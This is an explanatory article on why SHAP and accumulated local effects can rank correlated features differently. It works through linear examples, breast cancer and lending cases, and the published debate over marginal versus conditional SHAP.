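# Why SHAP and accumulated local effects rank correlated features differently

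## Correlated inputs and what an importance ranking measures

SHAP and accumulated local effects (ALE) both measure how much each input, or feature, of a trained machine-learning model matters to its predictions. Each method gives every feature a number, and sorting the features by that number produces an importance ranking. Zhu and Apley found in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) that the two rankings tend to be similar when correlations between features are mild. When features are strongly correlated, the two methods can rank the same model's features differently.

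The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Diagnostic)* (1995), a dataset often used in teaching, provides a simple example of correlated inputs. It holds 569 cases, each with 30 measurements of cell nuclei, computed from an image of cells drawn from a breast mass. One measurement is the radius, the mean distance from the centre of a nucleus to the points on its outline, and another is the perimeter. If nuclei were perfect circles, the perimeter would be 2π times the radius and would add no information. Real nuclei are irregular, so it adds a little. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education*, found strong correlations among several of the size features and interpreted importance by family of features. If a model receives both radius and perimeter and predicts malignancy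 well, which of the two is more important to its predictions?

SHAP values for correlated features can look strange. In *Predictive modeling for breast cancer classification in the context of Bangladeshi patients*, a model built from many small decision trees received both mean radius and mean perimeter. Perimeter had the highest positive SHAP values, while those for radius were predominantly negative. The paper interpreted this as suggesting that a lower radius goes with a higher likelihood of early-stage cancer. That is hard to believe as a claim about patients, because anything with a larger radius nearly always has a larger perimeter too.

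A simple example shows how such a sign can arise. Rescale radius and perimeter to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, call them r and p, and suppose they are equal in every patient. Three models that return r, p and 3p − 2r then give every patient the same score, but the first uses only radius, the second uses only perimeter, and the third uses both. In the third model, raising radius alone lowers the score, so a negative sign for radius would describe the function correctly. It would misdescribe the patients, because those with larger radii still receive higher scores.

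### Explaining the function and explaining the data

A fitted model is a function f(x), which takes a list of feature values x and returns a number. Zhu and Apley treat f as given and fixed, so the only randomness is in x. If f is a poor model, importance scores computed from it will be misleading, but Zhu and Apley regard that as a fault of f, not of the scoring method. This seems the right convention for comparing two methods, because any flaw in f affects both. Treating f as given also means that anyone who has the model can, in principle, compute its output for any x, including an x that no patient could have.

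Explaining the process that produced the data is a different task from explaining the model. Zhu and Apley illustrate the difference with the history of scurvy. A regression of scurvy in sailors on their citrus consumption would attribute the protection to citrus. But boiled citrus juice failed to protect sailors, because boiling degrades vitamin C, the actual cause of the protection, which the regression did not include. A score that puts all the weight on citrus describes the regression correctly but is a poor guide to choosing a ship's provisions.

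Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) gave the distinction its common name in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. In their first example, a person refused a loan wants to know what the bank's own model did with the application. Knowing what another model fitted to the same loans would have done doesn't help. In their second, a biologist wants to find the genes that determine how a leukaemia responds to a drug. Here the particular model hardly matters, since many models could represent the same biology about equally well. Chen and colleagues argue that the two aims call for different forms of SHAP. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes how to connect a model to the Shapley calculation as "a source of controversy".

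Applied papers often treat explanations of a model as evidence about the data. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME, another method for explaining single predictions, and found that 42% did this. They then simulated data with known effects. The explanations typically failed to match those effects, even when the truth was linear, the model predicted well and the features were independent. This is partly because a SHAP value depends on how far a feature is from its mean in the case being explained, as well as on how steeply the output responds to that feature. Correlation among the features made the mismatch worse.

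### Correlation, collinearity and interaction

Correlation usually means Pearson's coefficient, which measures how closely the relationship between two features follows a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of one feature's variance explained by a linear prediction from the other. Features are collinear when they are so strongly correlated that each can largely be predicted from the others.

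The variance inflation factor measures how much a feature's correlation with the other features increases the variance of its estimated coefficient in a linear regression. To compute it, one regresses the feature on all the others and takes the R² of that regression, which is the share of the feature's variance that the others account for. *Voxel‐wise supervised analysis of tumors with multimodal engineered features* gives the factor as 1/(1 − R²). If two features are correlated at 0.9, R² is 0.81 and the factor is 1/0.19, or about 5.3. In a linear regression on both, each coefficient has about 5.3 times the sampling variance it would have if the features were uncorrelated, and a standard error about 2.3 times as large. At a correlation of 0.98, the factor is about 25.

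Studies use different cut-offs for the variance inflation factor. *Risk factors and clinical characteristics of pernicious placenta accreta* uses 10 and *Application of a count regression model to identify the risk factors* uses 5, so a pair of features correlated at 0.9 would pass in the first study and fail in the second. The factor concerns how much the coefficients would vary if one refitted the regression to fresh data, and it does not measure anything inside a model f that is already fixed.

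Two features interact in a function f when the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. Interaction is a property of the function, so it is distinct from correlation in the data. In f = r × p, raising r by one unit changes the output by p, so r and p interact even if they are statistically independent. They do not interact in f = r + p, however strongly they are correlated. Some importance measures count only a feature's main effect, which is its average effect, while others count its total effect, which also includes every interaction the feature takes part in.

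### Shuffling one of two features correlated at 0.9

Suppose now that r and p are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9. The marginal distribution of r is its distribution over all patients, whatever their p, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The conditional distribution of r given p = −1 is its distribution among patients whose p is −1, with mean −0.9 and standard deviation about 0.44. A radius of r = 1 is therefore ordinary among all patients, but more than four standard deviations above the mean among those with p = −1.

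Shuffling the column of radii at random gives each patient somebody else's radius but keeps their own perimeter. This leaves both marginal distributions unchanged but removes the dependence between the features. The standard deviation of the gap r − p rises from about 0.45 to about 1.41. Among 10,000 real patients, the expected number with a gap larger than 2 is 0.08, and after shuffling it is about 1,570.

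The data region is the part of the input space where training data lie, and evaluating the model outside it is extrapolation. The point r = 1, p = −1 lies well outside this region. The functions r, p and 3p − 2r gave identical scores wherever radius and perimeter were equal, but at this point they return 1, −1 and −5. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, call such inputs "impossible data" and give the example of children who are retired. They hold that SHAP and ALE are both vulnerable to this problem, though ALE's small steps keep its artificial inputs close to real ones.

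Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, shuffles one feature in this way and records how much the model's prediction error rises. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) studied how the shuffled inputs affect this measure. In one simulation, the outcome depended on a feature x₁ but not on a second feature x₂, and the two had a correlation of 0.9. They trained random forests, which average many decision trees, on 200 points. Where there was data, the forest's predictions followed x₁, roughly as they should. In the corners of the feature space without data, the predictions also changed with x₂, because each tree used an average from one of the neighbouring corners that did contain data.

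Shuffling correlated features can change their importance rankings. In a simulation with ten features and 2,000 observations, Hooker and Mentch gave five features the same true coefficient and correlated two of them at 0.9. Random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature whose coefficient was a fifth larger. Linear regression kept the correct order. Shuffling is harmless when the fitted function follows the same pattern outside the region of the data as inside it. This is true of a linear model of a linear process, but generally not of a flexible model.

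Importance scores can also understate the role of correlated features. In scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*, a random forest reaches about 97% accuracy on the Wisconsin data, yet shuffling any single feature lowers its accuracy by at most 0.012 on the training cases, because the other size features still carry most of the same information. A new forest trained on one feature from each correlated cluster still reaches 97%. Each low score is correct for one feature taken alone, but adding the scores together would give the false impression that the forest barely relies on its features.

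### From single predictions to rankings

A local attribution divides one prediction, such as one patient's score, among the features. Global importance gives each feature a single number for the whole dataset. One can compute global importance by averaging local values, as Chen and colleagues do when they rank features by the average magnitude of those values. Without taking magnitudes, a feature that raises half the predictions and lowers the other half by the same amount would average out at zero.

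Analysts often compare two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation. With n features and no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a feature's positions in the two rankings. It ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, use its expected value to measure a ranking's stability. The coefficient can also compare two columns of data. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) uses it this way to sort the Wisconsin features into clusters, and keeps mean radius as one of five representatives.

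Spearman's rank correlation can be very close to 1 even when two rankings disagree about which feature comes first. If two rankings of five features differ only in the order of the top two, the coefficient is 0.9. With 30 features, the same swap gives 0.9996, and so does swapping the bottom two. This matters for collinear features of similar importance, which tend to be next to each other in a ranking.

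### SHAP, ALE and four causes of disagreement

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) in 2017. It divides the difference between one prediction and the model's average prediction among the features, using a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the gains of a cooperative game. SHAP values are local, meaning that each one applies to a single prediction. A feature's SHAP importance is the mean of the absolute values of its SHAP values over the data.

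*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) introduced ALE to plot a feature's effect without the extrapolation that older plots required. ALE averages how the model's output changes over small steps in the feature, at values of the other features that occur together with it, and adds up the averages to form a curve. The standard deviation of that curve over the data is the feature's ALE importance.

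When the two methods order correlated features differently, there are four possible causes, and more than one of them may be at work in the same comparison:

1. The methods measure different quantities. Each has a target quantity, the exact number it would return with unlimited data and computation, and for a given model and dataset the two targets may put the features in different orders.
2. An estimate is poor. Software approximates the target from a limited number of cases and calculations, and an error in the ranking that arises this way, with the model and the target held fixed, is an estimator artefact.
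3. The model behaves oddly where there are no data. A method that evaluates f far outside the data region includes those outputs in its scores, and a method that stays close to the data does not.
4. Retraining has moved the model's reliance from one correlated feature to another. Near-equivalent models predict about equally well but may use the features differently, so a SHAP ranking from last month's model and an ALE ranking from today's may describe two different functions. On the Wisconsin data, where the "worst" value of a measurement is the mean of its three largest readings, Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models that differed in random seed and data split, and the SHAP order of worst perimeter and worst area, which are correlated at 0.98, flipped between models 48% of the time.

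## How SHAP divides credit between correlated features

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates Shapley's rule with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Suppose the company has two employees, and the profit is 6 if only A comes, 4 if only B comes, 8 if both come and 0 if neither does. If A arrives first, A adds 6 and B then adds 2. If B arrives first, B adds 4 and A then adds 4. Shapley's rule averages each employee's contribution over the two orders, which gives A 5 and B 3. Each adds less when arriving second because their abilities partly overlap.

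### Shapley's rule

Let d be the number of players, S a group of them, called a coalition, and v(S) what that coalition earns. Player i's Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where |S| is the number of players in S and the sum runs over every coalition that leaves out i. The second bracket is what i adds by joining S. The first is a weight, equal to the share of all orders of arrival in which exactly the members of S come before i. There are d! orders in total. The members of S can arrive in |S|! different orders, and the players who come after i in (d − |S| − 1)! orders. With three players, the weight is 1/3 for arriving first, 1/6 for arriving after one particular player, and 1/3 for arriving last. With two players, the formula reduces to the average in the company example:

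φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1,2}) − v({2})].

In SHAP, the players are the features of one case, and a coalition is the set of features treated as known at one step of the calculation. The value function v gives the model's average output when only those features are known. It equals the average prediction when no features are known and f(x), the prediction for that case, when all of them are. SHAP uses the same model throughout, whereas an older method, Shapley regression values, trains a separate model on every subset of the features (Lundberg and Lee, 2017, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*). An exact calculation from the formula needs v for all 2^d coalitions of d features, according to *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). For the 30 features of the Wisconsin data, that is more than a billion coalitions, so software relies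 on shortcuts and approximations.

Shapley proved that only one rule has all four of these properties:

- Efficiency: the values of all players add up to v(all players) − v(∅). In SHAP, this is the prediction minus the average prediction.
- Symmetry: two players get the same value if they add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
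- Additivity: if one adds two games together, each player's values add too. The SHAP values of a forest that averages its trees are therefore the averages of the SHAP values of the trees.

These properties are less obviously right for features than for players. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, ask why the importances of features should add up at all when the features interact. If f = X₁X₂ and the two features are independent with mean 0, knowing only one of them leaves the average output at 0, so whichever feature is added second gets all of x₁x₂. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature half. The properties require this split, but the function itself doesn't imply that half of a product belongs to each factor.

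### Marginal and conditional value functions

All four properties concern the value function v, and there are different ways to build v from the same model f. Most models need a value for every input, so SHAP treats a feature as unknown by filling in many possible values and averaging the outputs. The two common versions of SHAP differ in where those values come from.

Marginal SHAP fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones. Its value function is v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], where x_S holds the known values for this case and X_rest follows the distribution of the remaining features over all cases. Suppose a patient's radius is one standard deviation above the mean and the perimeter is unknown. Marginal SHAP keeps that radius and averages the model's output over the perimeters of all patients. If several features are unknown, it takes their values from the same patient, so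 it ignores only the dependence between known and unknown features.

Conditional SHAP fills in the unknown features from their distribution given the known ones, so v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. For the same patient, it averages the model's output over the perimeters of patients with that radius, and nearly all of those perimeters are larger than average.

The two value functions agree when every feature is known and when none is, so both versions divide the same total. When only some features are known, the functions agree for every model only if the features are mutually independent, a condition that Sarpong and Commey (2026) state in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

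The name SHAP covers both versions because Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional expectation but approximated it by assuming independent features, which gives the marginal version. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal version is the correct definition, but this is still disputed. Recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used implementation for models built from decision trees, use the marginal version by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026).

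### A linear model with two correlated features

A linear model shows exactly how the two versions differ. Let f = b₁X₁ + b₂X₂, where X₁ and X₂ are normally distributed with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation ρ. The average of X₂ is 0 over all cases but ρx₁ over the cases where X₁ = x₁. These averages give the following value functions.

| Known features | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
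| None | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ | b₁x₁ | b₁x₁ + ρb₂x₁ |
| X₂ | b₂x₂ | b₂x₂ + ρb₁x₂ |
| Both | b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ | b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ |

In marginal SHAP, X₁ adds b₁x₁ if it comes first. If it comes second, it adds b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ − b₂x₂, which is again b₁x₁. The average is therefore

φ₁ = b₁x₁,

and likewise φ₂ = b₂x₂. The correlation does not appear. If the features had means other than 0, one would replace x₁ by its distance from the mean.

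In conditional SHAP, the order matters. If X₁ comes first, it adds b₁x₁ + ρb₂x₁, which includes what it reveals about X₂. If it comes second, it adds only b₁x₁ − ρb₁x₂, because X₂ has already revealed part of it. The average is

φ₁ = b₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(b₂x₁ − b₁x₂).

Zhu and Apley derive the same result with a third, independent feature in the model. The value for X₂ is b₂x₂ minus the same correction, so conditional SHAP starts from the marginal values and moves some credit from one feature to the other. Chen and colleagues explained the function x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at the point where every feature equals 1. With independent features, marginal and conditional SHAP both give 1, 2 and 3. If the second and third features have a correlation of 0.9, the formula above gives them conditional SHAP values of 2.45 and 2.55, almost an equal split, while their marginal values remain 2 and 3.

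When two features are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), conditional SHAP divides the credit equally. If both have the value x, each gets (b₁ + b₂)x/2, whatever the separate coefficients are. This applies to the three models of radius r and perimeter p that gave every patient the same score: r, p and 3p − 2r. For a patient with r = p = 1, marginal SHAP assigns 1, 0 and −2 to radius in the three models, and 0, 1 and 3 to perimeter. Conditional SHAP assigns 0.5 to both features in all three, which avoids the negative value for radius but means its values can't be used to distinguish the models.

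### An unused feature that outranks a used one

Conditional SHAP can also give credit to a feature that the model does not use. Suppose the available features are X₁, X₂ and X₃, and the model is f = X₁ + 0.4X₃, which ignores X₂. All three features are standard normal. X₁ and X₂ have a correlation of 0.9, and X₃ is independent of both.

Marginal SHAP gives x₁ to X₁, 0 to X₂ and 0.4x₃ to X₃. For conditional SHAP, setting b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0 in the formula gives x₁ − 0.45x₂ to X₁ and 0.45x₂ to X₂. X₃ still gets 0.4x₃. It does not affect how X₁ and X₂ share their credit, because it is independent of them and enters the function only by addition.

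In a case with x₁ = x₂ = 2, leaving X₃ aside, X₁ raises the expected output from 0 to 2 if it comes first, and X₂ then adds nothing. If X₂ comes first, it raises the expected output to 1.8, because cases with x₂ = 2 have an average x₁ of 1.8. X₁ then adds the remaining 0.2. SHAP averages over the two orders, so X₁ gets 1.1 (the average of 2 and 0.2) and X₂ gets 0.9 (the average of 0 and 1.8), which is 45% of the credit even though the model doesn't use X₂.

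Zhu and Apley rank features by the average of their squared SHAP values over all cases. The table gives the square root of that average, the root mean square, and the more common mean absolute value. Every SHAP value here is normally distributed around 0, so the mean absolute value is always about 0.80 times the root mean square, and both measures give the same ranking.

| Feature | Coefficient in f | Marginal, root mean square | Conditional, root mean square | Marginal, mean absolute | Conditional, mean absolute |
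|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| X₂ | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.36 |
| X₃ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Marginal SHAP ranks X₂ last, while conditional SHAP ranks it second, above a feature that, unlike X₂, changes the output. The root mean square of the conditional SHAP values for X₂ is ρ/2, so X₂ ranks above that feature whenever the correlation ρ is greater than 0.8. Both rankings use exact values for a known function and distribution, not estimates, so more data or better software would not change them.

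Conditional SHAP can give credit to X₂ without violating the null-player property, because X₂ is a null player only if knowing it never changes v, and knowing x₂ changes the expected output to 0.9x₂. Chen, Covert and colleagues distinguish this property of the game from a stricter one, that a feature absent from the model should get zero credit. For linear models, marginal SHAP always has the stricter property. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) shows that conditional SHAP is guaranteed to give an absent feature zero only if that feature is independent of the others.

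The same thing happened with a linear model that Chen and colleagues trained on health-survey records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Marginal SHAP gave body mass index no importance, but conditional SHAP gave it some because it is correlated with features the model used. Including body mass index in the explanation also lowered the relative importance of the other features, although the model was the same. In the three-feature example, leaving X₂ out of the explanation would raise the conditional score of X₁ from 0.63 back to 1. A conditional SHAP ranking therefore depends on which columns the analyst includes in the explanation, even columns that have no effect on the output.

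Correlation can also lower the score of a feature that the model uses heavily. In f = X₁ − X₂ + 0.5X₃, with the same correlations as before, a high x₁ implies a high x₂, which cancels most of its effect. The conditional root mean square is then about 0.24 for each of X₁ and X₂, compared with 0.5 for X₃, whose coefficient is half as large. Zhu and Apley regard such reversals as a fundamental fault in an importance measure, which assumes that importance should follow the coefficients. If importance instead means how much information each feature gives about the prediction, the low scores are reasonable, because knowing only X₁ or only X₂ gives little information about their difference.

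### Why SHAP importances do not add up to a total

Efficiency holds for each prediction separately. In the model 3p − 2r, a patient with r = p = 1 has marginal SHAP values of 3 for p and −2 for r, which add up to the prediction of 1. Taking absolute values before averaging removes the cancellation between positive and negative values, so this patient's values would add up to 5. Averaging the signed values would preserve the sum, but Zhu and Apley point out that this sum is zero, since differences from the average prediction average to zero.

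The mean absolute values in the table add up to 1.12 for marginal SHAP and 1.18 for conditional SHAP, but the predictions differ from their mean by 0.86 on average. An analyst who converts SHAP importances to percentages therefore divides by a total that does not measure how much the predictions vary.

Squaring the values does not solve the problem either. The variance of f = X₁ + 0.4X₃ is 1.16. The mean squares of the marginal values also add up to 1.16, because the two features the model uses are independent. The mean squares of the conditional values add up to only about 0.76, because the values for X₁ and X₂ are correlated and summing their squares leaves out the covariance. For the model 3p − 2r, with r equal to p, the variance of the output is 1, but the marginal mean squares add up to 13.

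A global Shapley value can divide the variance of the predictions among the features, so that the scores add up to that variance. Zhu and Apley describe such a measure and its drawback, which is that each score then depends on the other features' coefficients and on the correlations. If two features have equal coefficients and a correlation close to −1, their effects nearly cancel in the data, and both scores are close to zero even though the function uses both.

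### Does SHAP give one of two collinear features a low score?

Applied researchers often warn that SHAP may give a collinear feature a low score even though the feature is associated with the outcome. In *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) argue that this happens because the model has already accounted for the impact of other features, so the collinear feature does not improve its performance.

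In a linear model, correlation between features does not change the size of their marginal SHAP values. Suppose two standardised features are correlated at 0.9. If f = X₁ + X₂, the root-mean-square SHAP value is 1 for each feature. If f = X₁, it is 1 for X₁ and 0 for X₂. These values would be the same if the features were uncorrelated. Neither feature gets credit for coming first, because Shapley's rule averages over both orders. A low marginal score in a linear model with standardised features therefore means a small coefficient. In non-linear models, the marginal score also reflects how the function uses the feature, but this can include its behaviour at combinations of values that do not occur in the data.

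Salih and colleagues' explanation concerns how models are trained. A learning algorithm that has found most of the signal in one feature may give little weight to another that is collinear with it, and SHAP then describes the resulting function correctly. Their comparison of four kinds of classifier is consistent with this. They trained the classifiers to identify people who had had a heart attack, using 1,500 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study. The classifiers were about equally accurate, but body mass index came last of ten features in SHAP rankings for a decision tree and a logistic regression, and third for a boosted-tree model. The classifiers learned different functions from the same data, but the comparison does not show how much of the difference in rankings was due to collinearity, since the four kinds of model also differ in other ways.

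In conditional SHAP, correlation between two features brings their scores closer together, and at perfect correlation the scores are equal.

However, both versions can give low scores to every feature in a large collinear group. If f = X₁ and the features X₁ to X₁₀ are identical, conditional SHAP gives each a tenth of the credit. Verdinelli and Wasserman find the same dilution in a global Shapley value based on prediction error, where each of d identical features gets 1/d of the total. Marginal SHAP gives each feature a tenth only if the function spreads its weight evenly, as in f = 0.1X₁ + … + 0.1X₁₀. An independent feature with a coefficient of 0.4 would then rank above each of the ten, although together they move the prediction two and a half times as much.

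## Whether to fill in missing features marginally or conditionally

Marginal SHAP measures how a model's output changes when someone changes an input, while conditional SHAP measures how the expected prediction changes when someone learns an input's value. Suppose a program's score depends only on the perimeter of a cell nucleus. Marginal SHAP gives the radius no credit, because entering a larger radius without changing the perimeter leaves the score the same. Conditional SHAP gives the radius some credit, because a nucleus with a large radius probably has a large perimeter too, which makes a high score more likely.

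Researchers disagree about whether marginal or conditional SHAP should define a feature's importance. Supporters of marginal SHAP object that the conditional version can give credit to features the model never uses, while supporters of conditional SHAP object that marginal scores can depend on the model's output for impossible inputs. Both faults are real, and when features are strongly correlated, an analyst who avoids one usually has to accept the other.

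### The case for marginal SHAP

Janzing and colleagues distinguish a patient's real features from the numbers that someone enters into the program. Anyone can overwrite an input without changing the patient. The output depends only on the inputs, so finding the effect of overwriting one requires no knowledge of what causes what in the outside world. If one sets the inputs in a coalition S to the values x_S and lets the others vary as they usually do, the average output is

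E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

Judea Pearl's "do" notation means setting a variable rather than observing it. The right-hand side is the marginal value function, which is why SHAP with this function is called interventional SHAP. Conditional SHAP treats the known feature values as observed, so a feature's score can include the influence of other inputs that tend to vary with it.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, state an axiom called Dummy, under which a feature the model doesn't use should get zero attribution. They also point out that Shapley's uniqueness theorem can't settle the dispute, because it doesn't determine which value function to use.

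One experiment used records of 442 diabetes patients, with ten features and a measure of how far the disease had progressed a year later. The model was a Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. It kept only body mass index, blood pressure and one of six blood measurements, so the other seven features had no effect on the output. In the 20 cases explained, conditional SHAP still gave credit to the seven unused features, while a version of SHAP that replaces unknown features with the values of one reference case gave them zero.

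Sundararajan and Najmi then added a tiny amount of noise to the data, and conditional SHAP gave all ten features identical scores. They had estimated each conditional average from the patients who matched the case exactly on the known features. With the noise, no two patients shared a value, so whichever feature came first in an ordering identified the patient and received all the credit. Better methods for estimating conditional distributions can avoid this estimation error, but even exact conditional SHAP gives credit to features the model doesn't use.

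Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments, but these are weaker evidence. In one, they repeatedly drew four features at random from 561 smartphone measurements and fitted a linear model that predicted one from the other three. They defined a feature's true contribution as its coefficient times its deviation from its mean. In a linear model, this is the marginal SHAP value, so the test could only measure how far conditional SHAP departs from it.

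### The case for conditional SHAP

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that treating features as independent "may give very wrong explanations", even for a linear model. But they measure accuracy against conditional SHAP values, which assumes that those values are the right ones. Marginal SHAP values reflect a linear model's coefficients exactly, and are wrong only by that standard.

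Aas and colleagues also propose explaining predictions by groups of dependent features, which sometimes removes the disagreement between the marginal and conditional versions. In the earlier example of x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, the two versions split the credit differently within the correlated pair, but the pair's total is 5 in both.

A stronger argument against marginal filling is that it evaluates the function outside the data region. Filling in a random patient's perimeter next to a known radius creates the same mismatched pairs as shuffling the column, so Hooker and Mentch's objection to shuffling also applies to marginal SHAP. They repeated the objection in 2021 in work with Zhou, which *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* cites for the claim that marginal filling can inflate the importance of correlated features. As with shuffling, whether it does depends on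 how the function behaves outside the data region.

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) tested this on simulated outliers. Each of their datasets had 10,000 points with 20 features. In 99% of the points, all 20 features were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. They trained an isolation forest, which detects outliers by how easily random splits separate them from other points. The forest classified every point correctly.

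The first five features make a point an outlier, so Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as wrong unless those five had the largest Shapley values. Marginal SHAP was wrong for a quarter of the outliers with very little noise, and for two-thirds when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.15. Conditional SHAP was wrong far less often.

The errors came from the filled-in values. Suppose the known features are all close to 1. About half the time, marginal SHAP fills in the rest from a point whose features are close to 0. The mixture looks like an outlier, so the forest flags it, even when none of the five unusual features is in the coalition. The marginal values correctly describe how the forest responds to mixed inputs, but they fail to show what is odd about a real case, which is what people use an outlier detector to find out. The comparison favours conditional SHAP in one way, because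 Frye and colleagues knew the distribution of their simulated data and did not have to estimate it.

They also checked what conditional SHAP measures when a model is good. They trained a random forest to predict whether people had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no features, such as whether they had taken ecstasy. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of those features and used Shapley's rule to divide the gains in accuracy among the features. The result agreed with conditional SHAP for the original forest, but not with marginal SHAP. So when a model captures the data well, conditional SHAP shows which features are informative about the outcome.

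*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a compromise called JBshap, which weights the model's output by the probability density of the input, so outputs at nearly impossible inputs count for very little. The scores then add up to f(x)p(x) − f(x′)p(x′), where p is the density and x′ is a reference case, instead of a difference between predictions. A feature is guaranteed a score of zero only if neither the output nor the density depends on it. A radius the model doesn't use could therefore still get credit, because changing it alone makes the input less likely.

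### Does the model use a person's sex?

The two sides reach opposite conclusions about auditing a model for discrimination. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then trained it further, penalizing any change in output when they switched the person's recorded sex. The new network was as accurate as the old one and made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. Marginal SHAP now gave sex an importance of zero, while conditional SHAP gave similar results for both networks.

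Frye and colleagues conclude that marginal SHAP can hide a bias, since a model can infer a person's sex from other features. Sundararajan and Najmi worry about the opposite error. If a fairness rule forbids using some feature and the model doesn't use it, conditional SHAP may still give that feature a high score, wrongly suggesting that the rule was broken.

Marginal and conditional SHAP are both valid ways to check how a model treats sex, but they suit different rules. Marginal SHAP suits a rule against using the recorded sex as an input, although a zero average effect doesn't quite prove that the model ignores it. Conditional SHAP is relevant to a rule against predictions that vary with sex, but it doesn't explain why they vary. If men and women worked different hours, it would give sex some credit even in a model that used only working hours, and someone would still have to decide whether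 using hours is acceptable. Chen and colleagues note that a simple correlation analysis can also find features that stand in for a sensitive one.

### Choosing by purpose

According to Chen and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues suggested in a 2020 paper on the problems of Shapley-based importance that having two value functions, each with its own faults, is an irreconcilable problem for using Shapley values to explain models. Chen and colleagues reply that each version is meaningful when used for the right purpose. They recommend marginal SHAP for explanations that should be "true to the model", which they think covers most uses, and conditional SHAP for those that should be "true to the data".

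Their example of the first purpose is a refused loan. They trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by SHAP value and, in that order, replaced up to ten with the feature's average. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster when the ranking used marginal SHAP values than when it used conditional ones.

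This result was almost guaranteed. In a logistic regression, replacing a feature with its average changes the log odds by the coefficient times the feature's distance from the mean, which is exactly the marginal SHAP value. The experiment confirms that marginal SHAP predicts the effect of overwriting inputs. But applicants can only change their circumstances, which may change several inputs at once.

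Suppose a lender's model uses a card balance b and the share u of the credit limit in use, both standardised. Every applicant has the same limit, so u always equals b. The log odds of default are 3u − 2b, and an applicant has u = b = 1. Paying the balance down to the average would lower both inputs to 0 and reduce the log odds by 1. Marginal SHAP nevertheless gives the balance a value of −2, which suggests that paying it down would raise the predicted risk of default. Conditional SHAP gives each input 0.5, which at least has the right sign, but it would give the same values even if paying down the balance left u unchanged. Advising the applicant requires knowing how the inputs respond to an action, which neither version of SHAP shows.

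An applicant also can't change some features. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest comparing the applicant with a reference case that has the same age and other fixed characteristics, so that only features the applicant can change get credit. This choice of reference case comes in addition to the choice between marginal and conditional filling.

For the second purpose, Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia. They simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, trained a Lasso to predict it, and ranked the genes by both marginal and conditional SHAP importance. At every cutoff, the conditional ranking included more of the 40 genes than the marginal one.

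A Lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Suppose genes A and B have a correlation of 0.9 and only A affects the response. If the Lasso picks B, marginal SHAP gives A no credit, while conditional SHAP gives it part of the credit. If the Lasso picks A, conditional SHAP gives part of the credit to B, which has no effect. Conditional SHAP can't distinguish these two cases, so its ranking is better suited to choosing genes for further tests than to identifying causes.

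Using a different model can also produce such a ranking, without conditional SHAP. Chen and colleagues also trained an elastic net, a linear regression that tends to share weight among correlated features. Marginal SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes from the elastic net than from the Lasso, and did about as well as conditional SHAP did with the Lasso. Training the elastic net took seconds, while calculating conditional SHAP took six hours. Choosing by purpose is therefore a sound first step, but it doesn't fully settle the choice for either loans or genes.

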